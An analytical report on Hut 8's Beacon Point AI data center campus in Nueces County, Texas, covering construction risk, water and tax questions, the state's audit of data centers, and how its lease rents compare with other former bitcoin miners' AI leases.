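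Hut 8 has published nothing that makes Nvidia, as technology partner, responsible for a late or faulty building. If Nvidia is also the tenant, as the Financial Times reports, it will be accepting halls built to its own standard. That should reduce misunderstandings, but it may also encourage late requests for changes. Hut 8 says it has designed the campus around the tenant's "evolving requirements".

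### Who pays if construction costs too much?

The answer depends on the type of contract. Suppose Hut 8 and its contractor expect a building to cost $3.5 billion, and it ends up costing $3.85 billion:

| Type of contract | Who pays the extra $350 million |
|---|---|
| Fixed price | The contractor, unless the owner changed the design |
| Construction management with costs reimbursed | The owner |
| Guaranteed maximum price of $3.7 billion | The owner pays $200 million and the contractor $150 million |

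Contractors charge more for a fixed price because they take on the risk of overruns. A fixed price also works poorly when the design keeps changing, since the owner pays for each change. Under a typical EPCM contract, the manager earns a fee, while the owner pays the suppliers and builders and bears most overruns.

The Beacon Point contract may not be typical, because King & Spalding (2026) put its value at several billion dollars. A management fee of a few percent on this building would be only $100 million or $200 million, so the contract apparently covers the construction work too. It could cap the price or penalize delays, but it could also simply reimburse Jacobs for billions of dollars of work. Unless Hut 8 discloses a cap, it is safer to assume that its project subsidiary pays for most overruns.

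Hut 8 is managing construction of an AI data center itself for the first time, at the site of its December lease. It will have more control there but no outside manager to share the blame. That project and Beacon Point are both due in 2027, so Hut 8's senior engineers will have to divide their attention between them during Beacon Point's busiest stage.

### Delivery dates and progress on site

Hut 8 has given dates only for the first hall of each phase, the third quarter of 2027 for Phase 1 and the second quarter of 2028 for Phase 2. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *Hut 8*, lists expansions through 2031 without explaining them. A pace of one hall every two months would imply an end date two years earlier.

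The public evidence of progress is thin:

- In May, ENR reported that Hut 8 had paid its contribution to the utility's construction costs and started building the substation.
- In July, Hut 8 said that site preparation was underway. The statement comes in a passage about delivering Phase 2, so it may not describe the state of Phase 1.
- Baxtel lists the first building as under construction.

If Hut 8 was still preparing the Phase 1 site in late July, it had 11 to 14 months to finish the first hall. That is a short schedule for a building with this much piping and electrical work, though opening one hall at a time makes it more achievable. Photographs of a closed roof and installed cooling equipment by spring 2027 would be better evidence of progress than another statement that the project is on schedule.

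ENR gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for initial commissioning at River Bend, in Louisiana, with Jacobs again in charge. If late cooling equipment or failed tests caused a delay there, Beacon Point would probably have the same trouble two quarters later. A delay caused by a local problem in Louisiana would mean little for Beacon Point.

The documents also use the term "data hall" inconsistently. In May, Hut 8 described the whole 352 MW building as the "first data hall", while its chief executive called it the "first building". The June bond announcement describes six halls. A single 352 MW hall would be about six times the size of those in Nvidia's example, so the sensible reading is one building with six halls.

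The rent forecast depends on what "initial data hall delivery" means in the May announcement, which schedules it for the third quarter of 2027. If it means the whole building, a handover at the end of September would bring in about $132 million of rent by the end of the year, compared with $29 million if the halls follow one another every two months. The lower figure is safer for planning. Sources also differ on the size of the property, which is 521 acres in Hut 8's bond announcement and 525 in Baxtel's directory, but the difference doesn't affect the deal.

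### What could make the building late

In March, Nvidia put the backlog of orders for energy equipment at more than $300 billion. Ordering early, as Hut 8 has done, is the best protection against delays, but if the design changes, a transformer or chiller bought for one layout may not suit the next. A single missing part can also delay tests of a whole cooling system.

Beacon Point needs many electricians and pipefitters at the same time. The refineries and gas export plants around Corpus Christi hire the same trades, and overtime could push up costs even if the project stays on schedule. Hut 8 has not published the number of workers it needs. Building Phase 2 right after Phase 1 should help, since crews can move from one building to the next instead of leaving the area.

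**Storms.** Hut 8 plans to hand over its first hall in the middle of the Atlantic hurricane season, which runs from June through November. Hurricane Harvey came ashore about 30 miles from Corpus Christi in August 2017. Even a storm that doesn't damage the building can delay construction for weeks through evacuations and flooded roads. Hut 8 lists physical climate risks in general terms, without mentioning hurricanes. Construction contracts often give the builder extra time after a major storm, and the lease may do the same for Hut 8.

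### Will the building outlast its first chips?

Owners often replace AI chips after about five years, so the building may have to house three generations during the base term. Nvidia has planned a 576-GPU rack called Kyber for 2027, the year Hut 8 is due to deliver its first hall. Kyber uses 800-volt direct current, while the DSX building described above distributes alternating current. Nvidia says the 800-volt system can supply racks of more than 1 MW, and its *800 VDC Architecture* says the company will update DSX to include it.

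Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* warns that power and cooling equipment optimized for one generation of GPUs may become a constraint several generations later. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, also says that chips, cooling and power systems are changing faster than traditional design cycles.

Nvidia's solution is a power rack that stands in the same row as the computers and converts the building's alternating current to 800 volts of direct current. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says the rack will arrive in the second half of 2026 and require no changes to the building's electrical system. Nvidia wants customers to keep buying new chips, so it has a reason to make the upgrade sound easy. If Nvidia is the tenant, it also has a reason to make the upgrade easy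 in practice, because it will be renting these halls until 2042.

The most valuable parts of the site, the grid connection, the substation and the shell, should become obsolete slowly. If future racks use 1 MW each, 352 of them could use all the power in Phase 1 and leave much of the floor empty, but those parts would be as useful as before. The pipes, cooling units and wiring inside the halls might need replacing, and perhaps the floors too if the new racks are much heavier.

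During the base term, most of this risk falls on the tenant, which owes the rent even if its new computers don't fit. Hut 8 faces the risk when the tenant decides whether to renew. If refitting the halls cost $2 million per megawatt, an illustrative figure, Phase 1 would need about $700 million, or ten months of rent in year 16 after the 3% increases. The bond should be repaid by then, so the expense would fall on Hut 8's shareholders. They would pay less if the tenant had already modernized the halls, which depends on what the lease lets it alter and whether it must restore the original layout when it leaves.

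## Meeting local and state demands on water, taxes and power bills

Hut 8 is building its data halls in a region that is short of water. Weilbacher (2026) reported in May that the reservoirs serving the Corpus Christi area were below 8% of capacity. Hofmann (2026) wrote in *Beacon Point AI* that the county was under Stage 3 drought restrictions in June and that local leaders had warned the region could struggle to meet demand by December. Hut 8 promised never to use municipal water to cool the facility.

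### What a closed loop saves, and what it still needs

A closed loop reuses the same liquid, so almost none of it evaporates. Many older data centers cool themselves by evaporating water in towers. Removing 352 MW of heat that way would take about 3.3 million gallons a day at full load. Hofmann says Hut 8's loop holds 1.8 million gallons, which evaporative cooling at that rate would use up in 13 hours.

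The building will still need some water:

- **The first fill.** According to Hut 8's *Beacon Point*, a web page that answers residents' questions, the liquid will last four to seven years. Averaged over that time, 1.8 million gallons comes to between 700 and 1,200 gallons a day.
- **Top-ups.** Hut 8 says the loop needs no ongoing water. Oracle (2026), which describes a similar system in New Mexico with a first fill of about 2.5 million gallons, allows for a low volume of upkeep water. Repairs and leaks make Oracle's version more realistic, but the amounts should be small.
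- **Restrooms and sinks.** Hut 8 estimates 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day for each phase. That is 87 gallons for each permanent worker, far more than office staff normally use, so the estimate probably has room to spare. The whole campus would use about as much as 67 homes at 300 gallons a day each.
- **Construction and fire protection.** Hut 8's promise covers only cooling. Builders also need water for concrete and dust control. At Hut 8's Louisiana site, Mckendry reports, the company committed $16 million to water infrastructure that includes a dedicated line for fire protection. Its answers to Nueces County residents don't mention either use.

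Saving water this way takes more electricity, because fans and, on the hottest days, chillers have to remove the heat instead of evaporation. If this added 5% to the computers' power use, an illustrative figure, Phase 1 would need another 18 MW on average. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $8 million a year, or roughly $6 for every thousand gallons saved. The tenant almost certainly pays for the power, and in a drought the water saved is worth the extra expense. The fans also make noise, one of the neighbors' main complaints.

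### Where the water comes from and where it goes

Hut 8 says water for the first fill will be trucked in from outside Nueces County. Another community will supply it, but the company has not publicly named that community. At about 6,000 gallons a load, the first fill for Phase 1 would take about 300 truckloads.

The Coastal Watch Association, an environmental group formed in nearby Ingleside, is more worried about what leaves the site. Its outreach manager, Hector Gonzales, says in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott's audit* that the wastewater would probably end up at the nearby O.N. Stevens plant. That plant makes drinking water from the river, so it is unlikely to take wastewater. But Gonzales is right to raise disposal, because every few years Hut 8 will have to get rid of 1.8 million gallons of used coolant per phase, if Phase 2 has the same loop, and it hasn't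 said where.

In November, Corpus Christi voters approved water charges on large industrial users, but the charges cannot take effect for at least five years (Baddour, Salazar and Cihak, 2026, *Corpus Christi Approves Water Charges for Industrial Giants*). Such a charge would add little to Beacon Point's costs if the site uses as little water as Hut 8 promises. Still, the vote shows that local people have little patience left with heavy water users.

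### Jobs and taxes

Hut 8 expects each phase to involve an investment of about $8.5 billion and support about 945 construction jobs and 115 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $74 million. The company adds the two phases together to get about 1,900 construction jobs, but fewer people will be employed if crews move from the first building to the second.

Hut 8 declined to tell Hofmann whether it had received tax abatements, which temporarily reduce property taxes. County Judge Connie Scott, who heads the county government, said the county could not have granted any. A Texas county can grant abatements only under guidelines it has adopted, and the guidelines expire after two years. Nueces County's *Guidelines and Criteria for Granting Tax Abatement* (2024) may have lapsed, which would explain her answer. State law also bars school districts from granting ordinary abatements.

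Other Texas counties have granted large tax breaks. Guadalupe County approved an estimated $500 million in incentives for a $14.5 billion campus, according to The Real Deal's *Cloudburst Data Centers secures incentives for $14B project* (2026). Milam County gave Riot, another bitcoin miner, 75% off its property taxes for ten years, according to KXXV's *Paving the way for progress*. At Guadalupe's ratio, an abatement for Beacon Point would have cost about $590 million.

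Nueces County's guidelines justify tax abatements by the need to compete with other counties for new plants. A case near Houston suggests that some developers would build without them. Brazoria County commissioners unanimously refused to cut taxes on a $3.5 billion data center project, but The Real Deal's *Brazoria County rejects tax break for nearly $4B data center project* (2026) reports that it was still expected to go ahead.

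Hofmann reports that Beacon Point is projected to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue. That is plausible if the project gets no tax abatement. At an illustrative combined rate of 2%, the tax on a $3.5 billion building would be $70 million in the first year, and the tenant's computers are taxable too. Under the triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property tax.

The state may give up more tax revenue than the county. Texas exempts equipment in qualifying data centers from its 6.25% sales tax. Hut 8's figure of $8.5 billion per phase includes computing equipment. Subtracting Genoot's construction estimate leaves about $5 billion for that equipment, so the exemption would be worth about $313 million, or $2.7 million per permanent job. It would be worth several times more if the chips cost tens of billions of dollars, as Genoot has suggested, and the tenant would benefit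 again each time it replaced them. Neither Hut 8 nor the tenant has said whether it will claim the exemption.

The exemption may not last. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) reports a projected cost to the state of $3.3 billion for 2028 and 2029, up from $14.6 million for 2014 and 2015. At a hearing on August 19, a senior member of the Texas House said he would introduce a full repeal and expected it to pass, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The legislature next meets in January 2027, before the first hall is due. Repeal would mostly hurt whoever buys the chips, but Hut 8 could owe $62.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment it still had to buy for Phase 2, unless lawmakers exempted projects already under way.

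### Will household power bills rise?

Hut 8 tells residents it has prepaid for all the infrastructure needed to serve the site, so households will bear none of that cost. It also cites research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Charles River Associates that found no clear evidence that data centers directly raise residential rates. A large customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid.

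Even if the campus pays for its connection, it will still compete with households for electricity. At the average use assumed earlier, the two phases would consume about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. If Texas doesn't build power plants as fast as data centers, wholesale prices will rise for everyone. The research covers a period when data centers used far less of the state's power than they may soon.

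State officials are asking for more than Hut 8 has offered. In a letter published in June, Governor Greg Abbott pledged to make data centers add to the state's generating capacity as well as its demand (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Hut 8 has described batteries for Beacon Point but no power plant. In July, regulators said they would require data centers to help reduce residential bills, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). The lease determines how much of any resulting charge Hut 8 could pass on to its tenant.

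### Abbott's August directive

On August 3, Abbott (2026) ordered the Public Utility Commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center going through ERCOT's connection process before approving any more. A project that fails to comply must be "denied connection to the Texas grid". He cited requests to connect that had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and some data centers' failure to answer a required survey of their water and power use.

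Regulators must collect information from each project on:

1. tax breaks and other public money, received or expected
2. electricity use, and any generation of its own
3. water use, its source and the type of cooling
4. protection of neighbors from noise, light and traffic
5. ownership and control

Abbott addressed the letter to the two agencies, so it binds data centers only through them. Greenberg Traurig reads it as covering projects of 75 MW or more that are under ERCOT review. Hut 8 already has its agreement with AEP Texas, but ERCOT must still approve energization, so Beacon Point is probably covered.

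Hut 8 responded on August 10, when Genoot applauded the directive and said it was consistent with how the company develops sites. Hut 8 also said that the Beacon Point design includes battery systems to limit voltage problems. The batteries make it more likely that the campus can meet the state's rule on staying connected through disturbances, but the company did not give their size or cost. The rest of the statement committed Hut 8 to little that was new. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that several competitors made similar statements at about the same time.

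ERCOT postponed its Batch Zero study on the day of the directive. The commission then let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which advises developers to treat the audit as a condition for connection and financing. ERCOT said it would not approve any large data center to come online until after the November elections and would finish the audit in December (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). In September it prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). As of early December, no result for Beacon Point is public.

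Hut 8 plans to energize the site in the first quarter of 2027, and it can keep to that schedule if the audit ends on time and the company passes. A long wait for approval would delay the rent, as would a late grid connection.

Hut 8 seems well placed to pass. It can report closed-loop cooling, a paid-for grid connection and, if Judge Scott is right, no county tax break. Its weakest answers would be on noise and on generating its own power. Officials have less authority than Abbott's letter suggests. At the August 19 hearing, regulators conceded that they have no explicit power over effects on the community and would rely on developers' voluntary statements. Political pressure can still stop a project. In July, a developer called Diode gave up a planned data center in Henderson County because it did not meet the governor's directives or local expectations, according to the Office of the Texas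 Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026).

### Supporters and opponents

Hut 8 names the Corpus Christi Regional Economic Development Corporation, which recruits employers to the area, as a partner in the project (RTTNews, *Hut 8 Commercializes First Phase Of Beacon Point AI Data Center Campus*). The best argument for Beacon Point is that it would add billions of dollars of taxable property to a county that depends on heavy industry, while using very little of the county's water. Mark Escamilla, president of Del Mar College, says it would also give students a way into trades such as electrical work and air conditioning. Hut 8's August statement also included supportive comments from the county sheriff and from Scot Hafley, superintendent of the Calallen school district.

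Opponents say the people next door bear most of the nuisance. The campus could stand just feet from homes in Calallen, according to Molina (2026) in *Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise*. When Hut 8 presented its plans to the Calallen school board in August, one resident objected to having the campus near a grade school. Another blamed noise for migraines within three miles, KRIS 6 News reported. No computers were running at Beacon Point then, so that complaint must have been about construction or another site. Hut 8 is studying the noise and says it will act "if necessary", but it hasn't published a decibel limit.

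One resident told Molina, "Unless it's in writing, it doesn't happen." Corpus Christi is already arguing over a $1 billion cryptocurrency mine approved in 2022, because an agreement rewritten in 2024 left the promised details unclear, according to Bishop (2026) in *Corpus Christi City Council clashes over cryptocurrency mining plant agreement*. Hut 8 had no part in that project.

### Which promises can anyone enforce?

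| Commitment | Who could enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the grid connection | AEP Texas | Contract |
| Stay online through voltage dips | ERCOT | State rule |
| Answer the audit | ERCOT, by withholding approval | Condition for connecting |
| Pay property taxes | The county and other local bodies | Law |
| Use no municipal water for cooling | Nobody outside the project, as far as is known | Public statement |
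| Bring the first fill from outside the county | Nobody outside the project, as far as is known | Public statement |
| Create 115 permanent jobs per phase | Nobody | Estimate |
| Keep noise low | Neighbors, by suing for nuisance | Public statement, no stated limit |

The water promise is more credible than its place in the table suggests, because replacing dry coolers with evaporative towers would be expensive and the water utility would see the extra use on its meter. The job and noise promises have no similar safeguards.

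The lack of an abatement also gives the county less leverage over Hut 8. Abatement agreements usually set conditions, such as a minimum number of jobs, and let the county reclaim the tax break if the company breaks them. Nueces County appears to be getting the full tax without those conditions, and Hofmann reports that Hut 8 needed no city or county permit. The county could still ask for a separate contract capping municipal water use and nighttime noise, which would be a very small burden on Hut 8 if the company's own estimates are right.

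## Comparing the terms with other leases by former bitcoin miners

Other former bitcoin miners have also leased their power connections to AI companies, and their rents can be compared with Beacon Point's. Riot, a miner with two campuses in Texas, announced $28 billion for 910 MW in November 2026, and Hut 8 announced $7.2 billion for about 200 MW a month later. These headline totals are a poor guide because the leases differ in length, in the kind of megawatt counted and in how much the landlord has to build.

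### Putting the leases on one basis

Beacon Point's rent averages $1.86 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, or $1.31 million per megawatt of utility capacity, so a comparison has to use the same type of capacity for every lease. "Critical IT" means IT capacity, and "gross" or "interconnected" capacity usually means utility capacity.

Averages also make long leases look more lucrative, because they include more years of rent increases. With a 3% annual escalator, the average rent is 15% above the first year's in a 10-year lease, 24% in a 15-year lease and 30% in an 18-year lease. Comparing first-year rents avoids this problem. At Beacon Point, the first-year rent is about $125 per kilowatt of IT capacity per month.

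The landlord's own spending also matters, but public project totals don't measure it. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* calls Hut 8's River Bend campus a $10 billion data center. That works out to $41 million per megawatt of IT capacity, about four times Genoot's estimate of the construction cost, so the total must include the tenant's computers or later phases.

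### The leases to compare

River Bend is the closest match, with the same landlord, builder and type of lease. Hut 8 (2025) leased 245 MW of IT capacity there, served by 330 MW of utility capacity, to the cloud company Fluidstack. The rent is $7.0 billion over 15 years, with a 3% escalator. For the whole base term, Google, which S&P rates AA+, backs the lease payments and the property costs passed on to the tenant. Hut 8 expects net operating income of $6.9 billion, so it apparently pays slightly more of the costs itself than at Beacon Point.

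Hut 8 reports only the utility capacity for the December lease, which would support about 140 MW of computers if the ratio of computing to utility capacity is the same as at Beacon Point. The rent averages $400 million a year over 18 years. Neither EconoTimes nor Faisal reports a guarantor.

Riot's larger lease is at Corsicana. NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026) confirms that the 910 MW are critical IT capacity and that this is a powered-land lease. In such a lease, the landlord normally supplies land with a working grid connection and the tenant builds the data center. 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026) reports that the tenant is the same AI laboratory that leased Riot's Rockdale campus in August. The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) says Bloomberg identified that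 laboratory as Anthropic. If both reports are right, Anthropic is the tenant at both campuses.

Riot's Rockdale lease covers 191 MW of critical IT capacity and is worth $9.1 billion over 20 years, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. Two five-year extensions would raise the total to $16.1 billion, which matches rent rising 3% a year. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms* gives expected net operating income of $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion, which leaves 10% to 20% of the $9.1 billion for running costs.

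Cipher, another former miner, announced a lease at its Barber Lake site in Texas in September 2025. Fluidstack leased 168 MW of critical IT capacity, supported by up to 244 MW of gross capacity, for about $3.0 billion over ten years. Google backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Fluidstack later leased more of the site, but the figures below exclude that additional capacity.

| Lease | IT MW | Utility MW | Years | Average yearly rent per IT MW ($ million) | Average yearly rent per utility MW ($ million) | First-year rent per IT kW per month |
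|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point, each phase | 352 | 500 | 15 | 1.86 | 1.31 | $125 |
| River Bend | 245 | 330 | 15 | 1.90 | 1.41 | $128 |
| Hut 8, December 2026 | about 140 (estimated) | 200 | 18 | 2.8 | 2.00 | about $180 |
| Riot, Corsicana | 910 | Not given | 15 | 2.05 | – | $138 |
| Riot, Rockdale | 191 | Not given | 20 | 2.38 | – | $148, or $119 to $133 after running costs |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | 168 | 244 | 10 | 1.79 | 1.23 | $130 |

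The last column assumes that rent rises 3% a year under every lease. Hut 8 has announced that rate for its own leases, and the totals with extensions for Riot and Cipher are consistent with it. Correcting for these increases can reverse a comparison. Cipher's average rent is 4% below Beacon Point's, but its first-year rent is 4% above.

The leases also differ in who stands behind the rent and what the landlord has to build:

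| Lease | Who owes or backs the rent | What the landlord supplies | Construction cost per IT MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point | A company rated AA− or higher, reportedly Nvidia | Finished data halls | $9 million to $11 million |
| River Bend | Fluidstack, backed by Google | Finished data halls | $9 million to $11 million |
| Hut 8, December 2026 | An unnamed AI developer | A finished data center | Undisclosed |
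| Riot, Corsicana | An AI laboratory, reportedly Anthropic | Powered land | About $6 million |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack, partly backed by Google | Finished data halls | Not compared here |

Small leases can pay much less. *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD* (Wang, 2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD leased 25 MW at Rockdale for $311 million over ten years, or $1.24 million per megawatt a year. Riot is already collecting that rent. 品傳媒 reports that Riot's data center revenue was $18.4 million in the third quarter, of which only about $7.7 million was base rent and $10.2 million was the tenant's payment for fitting out the space. Hut 8's first revenue from Beacon Point could include similar payments, which would make the rent look higher than it is.

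### Why does the December lease pay so much more?

The December lease brings in 53% more per megawatt of utility capacity than the Beacon Point lease. Its longer term explains little of that difference, since its first-year rent per megawatt is still 46% higher.

The building might waste less power. If it needed only 1.2 MW of utility capacity for each megawatt of IT capacity, 200 MW would serve 167 MW of computers, and the first-year rent would be about $154 per kilowatt per month. That is still 23% more than at Beacon Point.

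Hut 8 clearly calls the 200 MW utility capacity, and EconoTimes notes that adding it to the earlier 1,330 MW gives the company's new total of 1,530 MW. Coincidentally, though, the first-year rent divided by 200 MW is $128 per kilowatt per month, the same as River Bend's rent for IT capacity. If the 200 MW were IT capacity, the December rent would be ordinary. The actual IT capacity would settle the question once published.

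A building could justify a higher rent only if it cost much more to build. Over 18 years, the extra rent has a present value of about $8 million per megawatt of IT capacity at an 8% discount rate. To justify all of that extra rent, construction would have to cost around $18 million per megawatt, compared with Genoot's $9 million to $11 million.

A weaker tenant does not seem to explain the higher rent either. At the 7.125% interest rate on Cipher's junk bonds, a 15-year lease would need about 7% more rent to be worth as much as Beacon Point's lease at 6.129%. Investors would have to demand roughly 12% a year to justify 46% more rent. The AI laboratory at Rockdale does not pay a rent premium anywhere near that large.

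The remaining possible explanation is speed. Hut 8 aims to finish the December project in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing. At Beacon Point, even the first hall isn't due until 14 to 17 months after signing. Anthropic's reported contract with Lambda works out to about $16.5 million per megawatt a year, if it covers one phase. At that rate, a tenant that gets its computers running ten months sooner could gain nearly $14 million of computing per megawatt, before subtracting the cost of chips and electricity. That could justify paying $8 million more in rent.

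A live grid connection is worth that much only if the building is finished soon after. Wang reports that Rockdale came with a 700 MW connection, yet its rent after running costs is close to Beacon Point's. The 20-year Rockdale lease runs to June 2048, which suggests the last part of the building won't be ready until about mid-2028. So the December tenant is probably paying mainly for an early finish, though Hut 8 has never built an AI data center itself.

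The market may have tightened as well. EconoTimes put the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $3.10 an hour in late November, up about 41%. Hut 8 may also need a high rent to replace lost mining income because, according to secwatch.observer, there is a notice to remove about 200 MW of American Bitcoin's machines.

The December announcement also gives a new base-term total of $35.4 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than Hut 8's known leases add up to, although the total with every renewal matches them. This could happen if a tenant had committed to years that were previously optional. One more year on each Beacon Point lease would add about $1.6 billion, but nearly three more years at River Bend would fit almost as well.

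### More rent for less building at Corsicana

Riot gets about 10% more rent per megawatt of IT capacity at Corsicana than Hut 8 gets at Beacon Point, although Riot spends less on construction. A rough way to allow for the difference is to subtract the yearly repayments on each site's construction cost from its rent. Repaying $1 million over 15 years at 6.129% takes about $104,000 a year. At a construction cost of $10 million per megawatt, Beacon Point has about $820,000 per megawatt left each year from its average rent after repayments. Corsicana, at $6 million, has $1.43 million left, or about 75% more.

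The gap could be even wider. 品傳媒 reports that Riot will put in only $2 million per megawatt, and that non-recourse loans, which the tenant will repay in stages, will supply the other $4 million. If the loans aren't available, the tenant will provide the money itself and recover it through rent credits. Those credits suggest that the $4 million may eventually come out of Riot's rent, so the calculation above counts all of it as Riot's cost.

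Riot also has an easier job than Hut 8. It must deliver the first 400 MW in September 2027, and rent on each stage starts no more than 60 days after Riot hands over the powered site. If the tenant builds the data halls, it pays rent while they are unfinished and bears any cost overruns. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 bears most of the risk of construction delays and overruns. But $6 million per megawatt is a lot for land and a substation, so Riot may be supplying more than the term "powered land" suggests.

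Riot's rent is presumably higher partly because its tenant, an AI laboratory that depends on rapid sales growth, is a riskier debtor over 15 years than a company rated AA− or higher. Riot also offers one tenant 910 MW on 332 acres of adjoining land at Corsicana, which few landlords can match.

### What the tenant's credit does for financing

Hut 8 paid for Beacon Point and River Bend with investment-grade bonds at 6.129% and 6.192%. Cipher's project company issued $1.4 billion of junk bonds in November 2025. They mature in 2030, long before the ten-year lease ends, so Cipher must refinance whatever it still owes then.

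River Bend and Barber Lake both have Fluidstack as tenant and Google as backer, so the difference in their ratings probably comes from the extent of Google's guarantee. Google covers the whole $7.0 billion of base-term rent at River Bend, but less than half of the original $3.0 billion at Barber Lake. Cipher also gave Google the right to buy about 5% of its shares, a cost that doesn't appear in the rent.

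NewsBTC reports that Riot sold 20,264 bitcoin for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly to build data centers, and issued no shares. Riot's part of the Corsicana cost is about $1.8 billion, roughly twice the $950 million of cash and bitcoin it held at the end of September.

Reports in late 2026 described lenders as more demanding toward former miners. Riot has some protection because its tenant has agreed to step in if lenders refuse to lend. Hut 8 has fixed the rent for Phase 2 of Beacon Point but not settled its financing, and it has announced no similar agreement.

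### Is Beacon Point's rent high, low or ordinary?

Beacon Point's rent is ordinary for a finished building leased in mid-2026. In the first year, it is 2% below River Bend's, 4% below Barber Lake's and within the range for Rockdale after running costs. Those gaps are consistent with Genoot's claim that Hut 8 could charge $5 to $10 more on some deals.

The strong tenant makes up for much of the difference in rent by lowering Hut 8's borrowing costs. Borrowing $4.25 billion at Cipher's 7.125% would cost Hut 8 about $42 million more a year, or $10 per kilowatt per month. Some of that saving reflects changes in the bond market and differences between the leases, but even half of it would offset Cipher's higher rent.

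By December, the rent at Beacon Point looked low. The Corsicana lease pays more for less construction, and the tenant of Hut 8's newest site pays far more for an early finish. Hut 8 can't raise the Beacon Point rent to match because it leased the second half of the campus in July at the May price. It gave up the chance to charge more in return for a strong tenant and a fully leased campus.

These rents are weaker evidence of a market price than the same number of leases serving different companies would be, because Anthropic is reportedly the tenant at both Riot campuses and the user of River Bend and at least part of Beacon Point. If Anthropic's need for computing slowed, a landlord looking for a new tenant in the 2030s might have to accept less than $125 per kilowatt.

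## What the lease does to Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner

Beacon Point's rent is large for a company of Hut 8's size, though it may be ordinary for the market. Each lease should bring in an average of $655 million a year in net operating income (NOI), more than twice Hut 8's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Until the first halls open, most of the company's revenue will come from bitcoin.

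### From mining coins to renting out buildings

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete for newly issued coins by making vast numbers of guesses. Electricity is their main running cost, so Hut 8 got practice in finding cheap power and building substations. It became a landlord to AI companies in these steps:

- **2023:** Hut 8 merged with another miner, US Bitcoin Corp. Faisal reports that Hut 8 agreed in December 2026 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the merger for $500,000 and some governance changes.
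- **2025:** Hut 8 moved its mining business into American Bitcoin, a company backed by sons of President Trump. American Bitcoin joined the stock market in September by merging with Gryphon Digital, which already had a listing. Hut 8 remained the majority shareholder and supplied the sites.
- **December 2025:** Hut 8 signed its first large AI lease, at River Bend.
- **February 2026:** Hut 8 sold its power plants, a portfolio called Far North.
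- **May and July 2026:** The tenant leased the two halves of Beacon Point.
- **December 2026:** Hut 8 signed another AI lease and changed its agreement with American Bitcoin.

In November 2025, Hut 8 (2025) called itself an energy infrastructure platform and listed bitcoin mining first among the uses it served. By August 2026, its new head of investor relations, Mark Eidelman, was objecting to Hut 8 being described as a miner that had moved into data centers. Hut 8's strategy as an energy company depends on grid connections and doesn't require it to generate electricity, so selling power plants is consistent with that strategy.

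### Why Beacon Point went to AI

Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin's machines because it wasn't sure the location would suit AI companies. On the August call, Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, said that as these companies' demand for computing grew, they came to treat location as a preference instead of a requirement. They could also pay far more than a miner. The site was undeveloped land, so Hut 8 could change the plan without removing an existing mine.

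Hut 8 calls this strategy "power first". Genoot described it this way: "We don't underwrite applications. We underwrite scarce power." Grid connections are scarce and take years to obtain, while the most profitable use for them changes. A company that controls a connection can offer it to whoever pays most at the time, so the site should keep its value even if one use disappears.

Beacon Point supports the argument, but the argument has been tested only in a rising market. Hut 8's computing segment earned a gross profit of about $48 million in the second quarter of 2026, when about 700 MW of the company's infrastructure served American Bitcoin. That is roughly $270,000 a year per megawatt. Beacon Point should earn $1.31 million a year in net operating income per megawatt of utility capacity, nearly five times as much, though the buildings cost far more than a mine.

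Going back to bitcoin would be much harder. If AI tenants disappeared in the 2030s and Hut 8 filled Phase 1's 500 MW with mining machines, the same calculation gives about $137 million a year, before the cost of the machines. Repaying the bond in equal installments would take about $479 million a year. The mining estimate is rough, because the segment also includes cloud services and some of the 700 MW may have been idle, but even twice that income would not cover the bond payments.

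The land and grid connection would still be valuable in that case, but the lenders could take them after a default. The power-first argument is therefore a better reason to lend against Beacon Point than to own Hut 8's shares.

Keeping a site available for a better use can also be expensive. Hut 8 changed its plan for Beacon Point before any mining machines had arrived, but in December it agreed to pay up to about $460 million to get back American Bitcoin's rights to space at other sites.

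### What the 2026 accounts show

In the second quarter of 2026, computing brought in $72.5 million of Hut 8's $74.9 million in revenue. Digital infrastructure, the segment that will include the Beacon Point rent, brought in $1.3 million, less than 2%, so early reports that lease revenue already dominated the company's business were wrong.

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $71.1 million, down 15% from $83.5 million a year earlier. The sale of the power plants probably explains more of the decline than any trouble in mining. According to Blockspace, the power business brought in $8.4 million and digital infrastructure $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2025. If both stayed at their second-quarter 2026 levels, lower revenue from the two accounts for about $11 million of the $12.4 million decline.

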